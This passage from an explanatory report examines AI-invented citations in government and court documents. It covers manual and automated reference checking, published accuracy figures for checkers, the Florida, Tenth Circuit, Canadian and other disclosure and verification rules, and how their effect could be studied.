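Of the 14 documents in the table, only the South African draft proposed rules for AI in general. The Minnesota declaration defended a law against deepfakes, and the judge did not suspend that law. The other documents cover subjects such as welfare, wind farms, health and immigration detention. The direct evidence of harm to AI governance is therefore one delayed policy and one expert's lost testimony.

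Most of the damage is to government in general. It affects AI rules because they go through the same ministries, committees and courts as everything else.

AI rules may be more exposed to invented references than most rules are. Much of the relevant research is recent, and models are least reliable when they cite recent work. Many AI papers also appear first as preprints, before peer review. Officials who write about AI may use chatbots more than other officials do, though that is a guess.

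On the other hand, journalists have more reason to check a government's AI policy, because careless use of AI in that policy makes a good news story. An invented study in a consultation on fishing quotas could easily go unnoticed for longer. To separate the two effects, someone would have to check the references in a random sample of one government's policy papers, on AI and on other subjects, including those that nobody has complained about.

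## How to check a reference, by hand and by software

Auditing a sample of policy papers would mean checking every reference in them, so it makes sense to do the quicker checks first. Searching for a title takes a minute or two and exposes most invented references. Reading a source takes much longer and can be limited to the sources that pass the quicker checks.

### Checking by hand

| Step | How to do it | What it exposes | What gets past it |
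|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the source exist? | Follow the link, search for the exact title, then look in the cited journal or law report | Most invented references | Invented references that other websites have copied, and all other faults |
| 2. Do the details belong together? | Compare the author, title, journal or court, date and identifier with a single record | Misattributed references, and invented ones with a real identifier | Unsupported references and false quotations |
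| 3. Can a reader open it? | Get the full text | Works that exist only as catalogue entries | Unsupported references and false quotations |
| 4. Does it support the claim? | Read the relevant part, and enough around it to see whose view it is | Unsupported references | Small changes to a quotation |
| 5. Is the quotation exact? | Search the text for the quoted words | False quotations | Genuine words taken out of context |
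| 6. For law, is it still in force? | Look up later rulings and amendments | Overturned judgments and repealed statutes | Changes too recent for the database |

The cited journal's archive is the best place to settle a doubt about a reference. Naddaf and Quill describe how *Nature* journalists checked suspicious papers by hand, trying the link or DOI first, then a web search, then the archive. A web search alone can mislead, because an invented work's title can appear online. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* found that one of the invented references at NeurIPS had also appeared in the reference list of an early version of another paper.

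Even finding the full text may not be enough to show that a reference is genuine. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) describes a cited paper that was not in the conference volume named in its reference. A text with the exact title was on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload a paper. It had empty figures and bullet points instead of paragraphs, and somebody had uploaded it on the day the citing paper was due.

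A lawyer who searches Westlaw or Lexis for an invented case may find the ruling that criticised somebody for citing it. Both services put a warning on such rulings, but the UNC Law Library notes that Westlaw's can take a day or two to appear.

The second step catches references whose link works but leads to the wrong source. A reviewer who clicks such a link and sees a real paper may not check further. One of the NeurIPS references had a valid arXiv number, but the paper at that number had a different title and different authors. Of the 100 invented references, 29 had both another paper's identifier and some other fault.

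The fourth and fifth steps need to be done together. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine takes on Shepards and KeyCite* (2026) describes a brief that cited a federal appeals court for the rule that "100% healed" policies break disability law. The phrase is in the court's opinion, so a search finds it, but only where the opinion describes the employee's request to return to full duty.

For the last step, lawyers use citators, which list later decisions that overturned or limited a ruling. The best known are Shepard's (from Lexis) and KeyCite (from Westlaw), and both cost money. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) notes that CourtListener, a free American database, doesn't show whether a ruling is still good law. The paper contrasts the patchy free access in the United States with Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly every judgment since 2001.

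When a source is out of print or behind a paywall, the author should be able to supply a copy.

### How a reference checker works

A reference checker automates the first two steps. It splits each reference into parts such as author, title, journal and year, searches for them in databases, scores how well the closest record matches, and flags any reference that scores too low. Common databases are Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and OpenAlex, a free index of research. For American judgments, Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024) accepts about 50 pages of text at a time and compares the citations in it with the nearly ten million in CourtListener.

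As a made-up example, suppose a program scores references by giving up to 50 points for the title, 20 for the author, 15 for the journal and 15 for the year. Its database contains a 2015 article on classroom noise by Anna Keller, and the program looks up three faulty references to that article.

| Reference | Title | Author | Journal | Year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: a 2019 article on noise and examination results, supposedly in the same journal | 15 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 50 |
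| Misattributed: the 2015 article under "Brandt and Keller", dated 2018 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 75 |
| Unsupported: the 2015 article, correctly cited for something it does not say | 50 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 100 |

With a threshold of 65, the checker flags only the invented reference. Raising it to 80 would catch the misattributed one too, but would also flag a reference in which a careful author left out a co-author and mistyped the year. No threshold catches the unsupported reference. *CiteCheck* (2026), which describes one such program, says the program does not test whether a source supports a claim.

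Some checkers can return a verdict other than real or fake. CiteTracer, built by Li, Lin and Ma (2026) and presented in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, has a middle category for references it cannot settle, such as one that cites a blog post or gives an author's nickname. To save time, it starts with the quickest search, through references it has already verified. It then follows any link in the citation, queries eight sets of scholarly records, and searches the open web last. It stops as soon as it has enough evidence that the reference is real.

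### Why checkers flag genuine sources

Checking software can only match references against what its databases contain. These databases often lack old books, foreign judgments and grey literature, meaning reports that ministries, charities and companies publish themselves. Government papers cite many such reports, so they will probably trigger more false alarms than computer science papers.

Software can flag genuine citations as false if it treats any case missing from its database as nonexistent. Liu and colleagues had AI models check excerpts from briefs that included 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often searched for the case elsewhere first.

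The program can also misread the document. İlter (2026) corrected his own earlier audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. The audit had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. He checked the 939 citations behind that figure and found that none was invented. His program had treated the text after many DOIs as part of the DOI, so the lookups failed. It had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

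İlter then worked from the papers' source files instead of the PDFs and searched again by hand for anything unresolved. He found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine were in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing. The original audit had therefore missed most of the invented references, and it had also flagged hundreds of genuine ones.

### How accurate the tools are

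*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* reports the most useful independent test. Two researchers at GESIS, a German social science institute, tried five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already verified each reference by hand and found 33 faulty, including some that cited real works but got details wrong.

| Checker | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
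|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The checkers that were best at finding faulty references also flagged about half of the genuine ones. The test covered only three documents, though, and HalRef is designed for papers in one conference's format, which may have hurt its results.

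The largest published test of GPTZero's checker is by Shi and colleagues, who were promoting a competing system. They found that GPTZero caught 338 of 467 fake references from real manuscripts and wrongly flagged 1,358 of 2,889 genuine ones. They report that their own system caught 444 fake references and wrongly flagged 149 genuine ones. They counted references to real works as fake if the details were wrong.

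The same test produced a less partisan result for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in a set that the researchers had assembled from clean database records and altered copies, but it flagged 1,379, or 48%, of the genuine references from real manuscripts. This difference in false alarms suggests that tests on tidy references can make a checker look much better than it will be in use. Shi and colleagues stress how similar the two sets are, and GPTZero did catch a similar share of the fakes in each.

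Tests that contain only invented references cannot measure false alarms. CiteTracer caught 97.1% of 957 invented references, most from 647 papers that the organisers of ICLR 2026 had rejected, but the set contained no genuine references that it could have wrongly flagged. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which describes a checker that relies mainly on mismatched authors, acknowledges that its own evaluation has the same gap. Mismatched authors are also an unreliable signal. In İlter's audit, nine of the invented references attached made-up authors to the subject of a real work, and an automated comparison of authors flagged only two.

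#### Legal citations

AI models can check more than a database lookup can if they can open and read the cited cases. Liu and colleagues tested this on legal texts, mostly excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use. They put errors such as nonexistent cases, altered quotations and reversed holdings into half of the brief excerpts, and let the models search CourtListener and the web.

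GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, run in Claude Code, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 found 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, which a simple checker would miss entirely, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Free copies of judgments often lack the official page numbers, so a better model would not fully solve that problem.

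The models also found more than ten citation errors that the original authors had made. Whole briefs would be harder to check than these excerpts, though. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations, while a typical excerpt had two.

### Who sells checkers and what they claim

IOP Publishing screens submissions to all of its own journals with Veracity, a checker made by Grounded AI. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley, Grounded AI's head of product, calls the problem "entirely solvable with the right verification procedures". That is more plausible for checking that a source exists and is cited with the right details than for checking that it supports the text citing it. Even on existence, *Nature* checked Veracity's 100 top suspects by hand and cleared 22 of them.

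Lawyers can choose from a growing number of citation checkers. Charlotin built PelAIkan from his database of court decisions. BriefCatch offers its RealityCheck tool to American federal and state courts, according to Above the Law's *New tool catches AI hallucinations in legal briefs* (2026). Filevine's checker gives citations labels such as "suspect", "mischaracterized" or "wrong case name". Black, who works for a legal software company, lists seven tools in *Fighting Hallucinations*, including Clearbrief and LawDroid CiteCheck AI, but gives no accuracy figures.

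BriefCatch and Filevine have demonstrated their tools on briefs in which courts had already found faults. These demonstrations show that the tools can catch such faults, but not how often they flag sound citations. Nobody appears to have published an independent accuracy test of PelAIkan, RealityCheck or Filevine's checker. A court considering buying one could run it on old briefs whose citations a librarian has already verified.

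### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a checker far better than those in the GESIS test can produce mostly false alarms if invented references are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of invented references and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If p is the share of references that are invented, then:

share of flags that are right = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

| References checked | Invented | Invented and flagged | Genuine but flagged | Share of flags that are right |
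|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 6 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4.8 | 49.8 | 9% |
| 9,012 | 13 | 12.4 | 450 | 3% |

The top row has the numbers from South Africa's draft AI policy. The checker would raise about nine flags, and most would be right. The middle row could be a ministry's output over several months. The checker would raise about 55 flags, of which 50 would be false alarms. The bottom row has the numbers from İlter's second audit.

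If we use RefChecker's results from the GESIS test instead of 95% and 5%, the South African list would produce about 37 flags, only 16% of them for invented references.

A person therefore has to review each flag before anyone acts on it. By the 95% and 5% figures, a list of 67 genuine references would get about three flags, so an official who rejected a submission for having three would often punish an honest author. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which proposes a checking routine for student dissertations, also recommends human review, because databases have gaps and authors format references in odd ways. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, uses software to find references that look unusual, then looks them up herself. In January 2026 she rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions for fake references.

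The checker still saves a lot of work. At ten minutes each, looking up 1,000 references would take about 167 hours, while reviewing 55 flags would take about nine. The references that pass are very likely to exist. On average, one invented reference would pass in every four lists of 1,000. Staff could spend some of the time saved reading the sources that matter most to the decision.

### Letting the model cite only by number

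Spinellis argues in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* that changing how people create documents is more productive than hunting for errors afterwards. One such change is to stop the model from writing references at all.

Tay describes how this works. A database gives every passage a unique number. When someone asks a question, the software retrieves the relevant passages and gives them to the model along with their numbers. The model writes its answer and puts only a number after each claim, for instance "The twelve schools were louder in the afternoon [R-14]". Ordinary code then checks that R-14 was among the retrieved passages and replaces it with the author, title, journal and year from the database. If the model makes up a number, the code finds no match and rejects it.

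*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* compared ways of producing references with an AI model. The model had to identify 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", in three separate runs. With ordinary web search, 28.2% of its records were perfect and 6.7% had false details, such as an unfamiliar name changed to a more common one. When the model could search a bibliography but had to write out the records itself, 47.1% were perfect, and most of the rest lacked details such as the DOI. When it gave only the record's key and code fetched the entry, 82.7% were perfect and none had false or missing details.

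Even then, 15.7% of the records weren't for the paper the user wanted, mostly because a description fitted more than one. A reference checker would pass all of these because the references were real and correctly written, though a person who knows the subject might notice the mistake.

A second test, in *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026), used 300 fabricated references. It tested an assistant that answers questions from a research group's own collection, and the assistant never produced a false citation to that collection. With 300 trials, the true rate of false citations could still be as high as about 1%.

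They also removed the papers containing the answers to questions the assistant had previously got right. The assistant then declined to answer about eight or nine in ten of those questions, depending on the model. It answered the others anyway, so a model that cannot invent a reference can still make a claim without having the source for it.

Citing by number also doesn't ensure that the passage supports the claim. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that makes this easier to check by listing each claim beside the exact passage cited for it. A reader can then compare the two without searching a 200-page report.

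The method also needs a collection with reliable records, and the open web is not such a collection. It protects only the text the system produces, not later edits. A ministry that then edits the text with an ordinary chatbot would be safer adding the references last or comparing the final list with the original.

### Traces that AI tools leave

ChatGPT adds the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com" to links, and the tag remains when someone copies the link into a document. Bienz and colleagues found the tag in a published paper whose authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar. A Google Scholar search for links with this tag returned nearly 17,000 articles.

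The word "oaicite" is another trace. OpenAI's software uses it in a placeholder that normally appears on screen as a link to a source. The placeholder can remain when someone copies the text elsewhere.

Both traces are good evidence that somebody used an OpenAI tool, but neither shows that the source is false. Software that estimates whether AI wrote a text has the same limitation. The GESIS researchers consider such software unsuitable for checking references because it does not look up the sources.

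Unfilled blanks reveal more about the reference itself. One of the invented references at NeurIPS listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and included a note that the arXiv number would be added later. Either a model or a person using a template could have left these placeholders, but they show that nobody finished the reference, let alone checked it.

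## Rules that require disclosure or checking, and whether they work

Rule 11, which Judge Castel applied in *Mata*, prohibited careless filings in American federal courts long before chatbots existed. The signer, who may be a lawyer or a person without one, certifies that the filing has no improper purpose, that existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims have evidence or probably will. This covers only what the signer knows and believes after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Lawyers also have a duty of candour not to knowingly mislead a court about the law.

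Rule 11 clearly covers invented cases, but its text does not mention citations. Some judges see this as a gap and have filled it with standing orders, which apply to every case before a particular judge or court. In *Rules Suggestion* (2026), Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, asked the federal judiciary to amend Rule 11 so that judges would have no reason to issue more standing orders. Rule 11 is also slow when an opponent invokes it, because the opponent must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw the faulty filing.

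### Six kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | What it requires | How it should help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty, such as Rule 11 | The signer makes a reasonable inquiry | The signer is responsible whatever tool they used | Many people who represent themselves have never heard of it |
| Disclosure rule | The author states whether, and sometimes how, they used AI | Readers know when to look more closely | Careless authors stay silent |
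| Verification rule | The author confirms that the sources exist and that the citations are accurate | It prompts the check itself | Readers have only the author's word |
| Ban | The author does not use AI for some or all of the document | It removes one cause of invented references | Breaches are hard to prove, and honest people lose useful help |
| Duty to attach or link | The author supplies each source, or a link to it | An author will struggle to supply what does not exist | It adds work, and a chatbot can write the missing source too |
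| Screening on receipt | The recipient runs a reference checker over every document | It does not depend on the author | False alarms, and no protection against unsupported references |

### Florida's verification rule

By early 2026 several of Florida's judicial circuits had their own orders on AI, with different requirements for disclosure and certification. On 28 May the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) replaced them with one sentence, in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, docket SC2026-0673. Under the amended rule, in force since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing in the state's courts, lawyer or not, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". If this representation is false, the court may, after hearing from the signer, impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

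The justices added the sentence because of generative AI but did not mention AI in it. A lawyer who copies an invented case from a colleague's old brief breaks the rule just as a ChatGPT user does, so the judge does not have to find out which happened. That would avoid a dispute in a case like Nebraska's *State v. Smith*, where the lawyer denied that anyone had used AI for the faulty passage.

In a companion order issued the same day, Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz barred Florida's courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. He called the local orders reasonable but thought that having different rules in different courts served court users badly. Courts may still warn people about AI and set rules for their own staff.

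The new sentence has some gaps. It covers only legal authorities, so it would not have applied to the invented academic articles Jeff Hancock cited. The justices did not define "accurately cited", which could mean only that the name, number and court are right, or also that the case supports the point. Filers make the promise by filing, without signing a separate certificate. That avoids paperwork, but someone handling their first lawsuit may never learn of the promise.

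A signer in Florida vouches for the grounds of a filing only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The promise about authorities has no such limit, so a careful lawyer misled by a database error would technically break it, though a judge could decline to punish that. Barksdale sent her suggestion the day after the Florida decision and borrowed its language. But she would put the new promise under Rule 11's existing introduction, so a federal signer would vouch only for what a reasonable inquiry had shown, which is fairer to careful lawyers but gives careless ones more room to argue.

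### Other courts that require checking

The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, posted a rule on 20 November 2026 that takes effect at the start of 2027. Lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations in filings that use AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The court may fine violators, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or treat the affected argument as waived. A waiver may do the most harm, since the client loses an argument that might have succeeded with a real citation.

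According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Reuters, the court's September proposal would have made it the first of the 13 federal appeals courts with a specific requirement on AI. The proposal also called for a person to check the legal analysis. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that nobody had checked.

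The Fifth Circuit dropped its own plan for such a rule in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem of invented references "shows no sign of abating", but it still relied on the existing rules.

State courts are also moving towards verification. In June 2026 Connecticut's judges ordered lawyers and self-represented people to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence produced by generative AI, and threatened sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. This rule is broader than Florida's because it covers evidence, although it applies only to AI output. In Pennsylvania, a committee advising the state's Supreme Court was still weighing whether to require verification in November, according to Altoona Mirror's *State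 may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026).

A single rule for all federal courts looks further off. The committee on civil rules was due to consider Barksdale's suggestion in October, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*. Broader federal work on AI rules has stalled over the burden on litigators and how to define AI, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were close to shelving a prominent project.

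### Disclosure orders in the United States

American disclosure rules began with individual judges. According to *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued the first standing order on generative AI on 30 May 2023, three days after *The New York Times* reported on *Mata*. Starr objected to false citations, and also pointed out that AI programs, unlike lawyers, swear no oath. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, wanted parties to name the tool and explain how they had used it, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Courtrooms Start Mandating Disclosure Regarding the Use of AI*.

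A few federal judges banned the use of AI in drafting, as *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* reports, while others only reminded lawyers that Rule 11 applies to AI-written text. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas at first aimed its local rule at people representing themselves, so the rule did not cover lawyers. The court later announced that it would revise the rule, as described in Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

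UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) found that many of these orders treat "AI" and "generative AI" as the same thing. Read literally, an order to disclose any use of AI could cover a spelling checker or the ranking of results in a legal database. If nearly every lawyer has to disclose AI use, the judge learns very little from the disclosure.

Under the *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, Judge Nina Wang of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado requires a certificate with every filing, even if nobody used AI. If somebody did, everyone who helped draft the filing must certify that a human reviewed the AI's text for accuracy and that the citations are to real cases. A lawyer who copied an invented case by hand could still truthfully certify that no AI was involved, without certifying anything about the citations.

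In April 2026 a litigant challenged what appears to be the same order, arguing that it concerned work product (a lawyer's private preparation for a case) and amounted to "legislating from the bench". The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported that the court found the arguments meritless.

### Canada's declaration

Canada's Federal Court has required disclosure of AI-generated content since late 2023. Under its current notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (7 May 2024), a document prepared for a lawsuit that contains such content must include a declaration in its first paragraph, covering either the whole document or particular paragraphs. The declaration is only meant to inform the court and the other side "so that they can govern themselves accordingly".

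Hardly anyone complied. The court's chief justice, Paul Crampton, said that of almost 28,000 filings in 2024, "only three or four" declared any AI use, according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. Some of the rest must have contained no AI-generated text, though nobody knows how many. But if just 1% of the filings contained it, about 280 needed a declaration, and more than 98% of those lacked one.

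The judges knew before the end of the year that lawyers and litigants were not disclosing their use of AI. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes videos the judges posted to explain how to comply. Crampton's figure does not show why people failed to disclose. Some had probably never seen the notice, and others may have feared that a declaration would make a judge distrust their argument.

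In *Hussein v Canada*, a lawyer revealed the use of AI only after the court had issued four directions. Associate Judge Moore called AI "a perfectly valid tool" but said that its use must be declared and a human must verify its output. The judge treated the late admission as an attempt to mislead the court and ordered the lawyer to pay $100 personally, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. An order that small is unlikely to make other lawyers declare their use of AI.

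### England and Wales, and New South Wales

When the High Court in London ruled on the citation of the invented *El Gendi* case in June 2025, it relied on lawyers' existing duties and its own existing powers. It also said that guidance on AI was not enough on its own, and called on the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to take practical steps. The number of known cases has kept growing. A list of confirmed and suspected cases kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

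The Supreme Court of New South Wales went much further in a practice note that took effect in February 2025. It banned the use of generative AI to write affidavits and witness statements, because these should contain a person's own knowledge. It allowed AI for written legal arguments, but the author had to verify that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant, and could not leave that check to another AI tool. This division is sensible because an AI-written argument may be good if its sources are real, but checking the citations in a witness statement would not show whether it came from the witness's own memory.

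### Disclosure or verification

| Rule | When it applies | What the filer vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Every filing | Legal authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| Tenth Circuit, from 2027 | Filings that use AI | A human verified the authorities and quotations |
| Connecticut | Material that generative AI produced | The filer independently verified citations, authorities and evidence |
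| Judge Wang in Colorado | Every filing | Whether anyone used AI and, if so, that a human reviewed its text and the citations are real |
| Canada's Federal Court | Documents with AI-generated content | Which parts AI generated |

Declaring AI use might help a judge who lacks time to look up every citation choose which filings to check, but probably less than it seems. Suppose, for example, that lawyers use AI for 60% of filings, and that 2% of those filings and 0.5% of the others contain an invented case, making the overall rate 1.4%. If everyone answers honestly, a declaration raises the judge's estimate from 1.4% to 2%, which hardly justifies treating the two groups differently. People who take the trouble to declare are probably also more likely to check their citations, so a declaration could even be a good sign.

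Disclosure also burdens honest users. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, Sookman objected to the original Canadian notice because he saw no convincing reason for a declaration once a human had verified the content. Legal scholars have worried that American orders might discourage people from using AI and make it harder for those without a lawyer to access the courts.

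Disclosure makes more sense where the reader cares about how the text was written. A judge weighing a witness statement has a reason to know whether the witness chose the words. A department paying a consultant by the hour wants to know what it is paying for, and whether confidential material went into a public chatbot. Disclosure is less useful for establishing whether a cited case exists, because the reader can look it up.

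Verification rules directly address faulty citations, but they depend on the author's honesty. In *Mata*, Peter LoDuca signed the brief without looking up any of the cases, although his signature certified that he had made a reasonable inquiry. He could just as easily have signed an additional statement that he had checked the citations. Pfefferkorn would like every court to require lawyers to declare that they understand AI's fallibility and have taught their staff about it, and every state bar to provide compulsory training. Even then, she expects some lawyers to make the declaration and still file AI-tainted briefs.

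A certificate can still help people who mean well, because having to sign the words "these cases exist" may make them think for the first time about how to check. If a case turns out to be invented, the certificate also makes the judge's job easier, since nobody needs to argue about what a reasonable inquiry would have been. But a certificate on every filing takes time. If each took two minutes, users of a court with 28,000 filings a year would spend about 930 hours a year on certificates, not counting the time needed to check the cases.

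On balance, a verification rule is better for citations than a disclosure rule, and the best feature of Florida's rule is that it doesn't mention AI. A short reminder at filing would fix its main practical weakness. The rule should also specify whether it covers quotations and descriptions of what a case decided. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, warns that AI tools also produce false claims and quotations that are hard to discover, and the Fifth Circuit made a similar observation in February. A rule that only requires checking that a case exists would miss most of these errors.

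### Attaching the source and screening on receipt

A federal appeals rule that predates chatbots already requires a party who cites an opinion that is not in a publicly accessible database to file a copy. A court could extend this requirement to every cited authority, and a hyperlink would usually be enough. An author who tries to link to a nonexistent case has to notice that no page for it exists.

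*Mata* shows why a link is safer than a copy. When Castel ordered LoDuca to file the missing judgments, LoDuca filed texts that ChatGPT had written. A link to the court's own website or an established database leads to a record that the filer does not control. Requiring links would burden people without a Westlaw or Lexis subscription, so the rule would have to accept free databases and excuse older cases missing from them.

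Under screening on receipt, the court checks the citations itself when a filing arrives. If a court received 28,000 filings a year with ten citations each, and its software wrongly flagged 1% of the citations, a clerk would face about 2,800 false alarms a year, or 11 every working day. A court with staff to spare could manage this, provided that a flag leads only to a question to the filer and not to automatic rejection.

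### Governments and parliaments

The government cases described earlier led to a withdrawal, corrections and a refund, but none of these requires anyone writing a later report to check its sources. The framework that Australian senators suggested for AI-assisted submissions is not binding either.

The courts' verification rules would need some changes to work in a ministry, because they depend on a signer and a policy paper often has none. A ministry could name an official for each paper to confirm, before it goes to the minister, that somebody has opened every source and found that it supports what the paper cites it for. At ten minutes each, finding the 67 academic references in the South African draft would have taken about 11 hours. Reading the relevant passages would have taken longer, but still far less time than rewriting the policy and repeating the consultation.

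The department can write the same promise into consultants' contracts and make payment depend on it. This gives the department more leverage than most courts have over a lawyer, because it can refuse an unfinished report without proving bad faith or holding a hearing. The contract should cover the sources in the final version, after any AI editing.

Parliaments have less scope to impose such rules. The Australian Senate can already treat knowingly giving a committee false evidence as contempt, but that does not cover someone who believed a chatbot's invented references. Requiring a certificate with every submission would deter some of the people committees most want to hear from. A committee could instead ask for one only from organisations, or only from submitters who include a reference list. Either rule would exempt individuals who cite no sources.

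### What the evidence shows so far

The best compliance figure, from Canada, suggests that a disclosure rule without reminders or regular enforcement achieves almost nothing. There is no similar figure for verification rules. Nobody appears to have compared the number of invented references in courts with and without such rules, so opinions rest largely on trends. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the current mixture of orders "has done little" to stop fake citations, and calls for a nationwide rule with a stronger deterrent. Fake citations persist despite the orders, but that does not show how many there would have been without them.

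Since then the quarterly number of cases has fallen. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). At that pace the fourth quarter would end a little above 200. His database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and late November, about 3.4 a day, down from around five a day in the preceding months.

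Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin adds decisions he has not found yet, since recent quarters are always the least complete. The rest is good news, but the new verification rules explain little of it. The decline began before Florida's rule took effect in mid-June, and the Tenth Circuit's has not yet taken effect. The database also covers dozens of countries, so a change in one state would barely move the total. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. He now says there are not "that many cases, all things considered", which is also an argument against burdening every filer with a new certificate.

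A proper test would compare courts over the same months, when everyone has access to the same models. Federal trial courts generally assign cases to judges at random, so where only some judges in a court have a standing order on AI, similar cases fall under different rules. The comparison would be imperfect because the same lawyers appear before both groups of judges, and a habit learned for one judge may carry over to others. Researchers could also include courts with no such orders. Baker Botts, a law firm, reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, will not issue AI-specific orders.

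Florida's rule change on 15 June offers another way to test whether verification rules work. It added a verification rule in circuits that had no local order, only the general duty, and replaced one requirement with another in the rest. Researchers could compare filings from before and after the change in both groups, and in a state that changed nothing, to see whether invented references fell faster in the circuits that had no local order.

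Either design, like a test of sanctions, would need random samples of filings, and the samples would have to be large. If 1% of filings contain an invented case and a rule halves that, a study would need about 4,700 filings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the starting rate is 5%, it would need about 900 in each group.

The same samples could show whether false quotations and unsupported references also fall, or whether authors only learn to confirm that a case exists. Researchers should also record how many self-represented people had a filing rejected for lacking a certificate, and how many of them never filed again, because a rule could reduce invented references simply by driving these people away.
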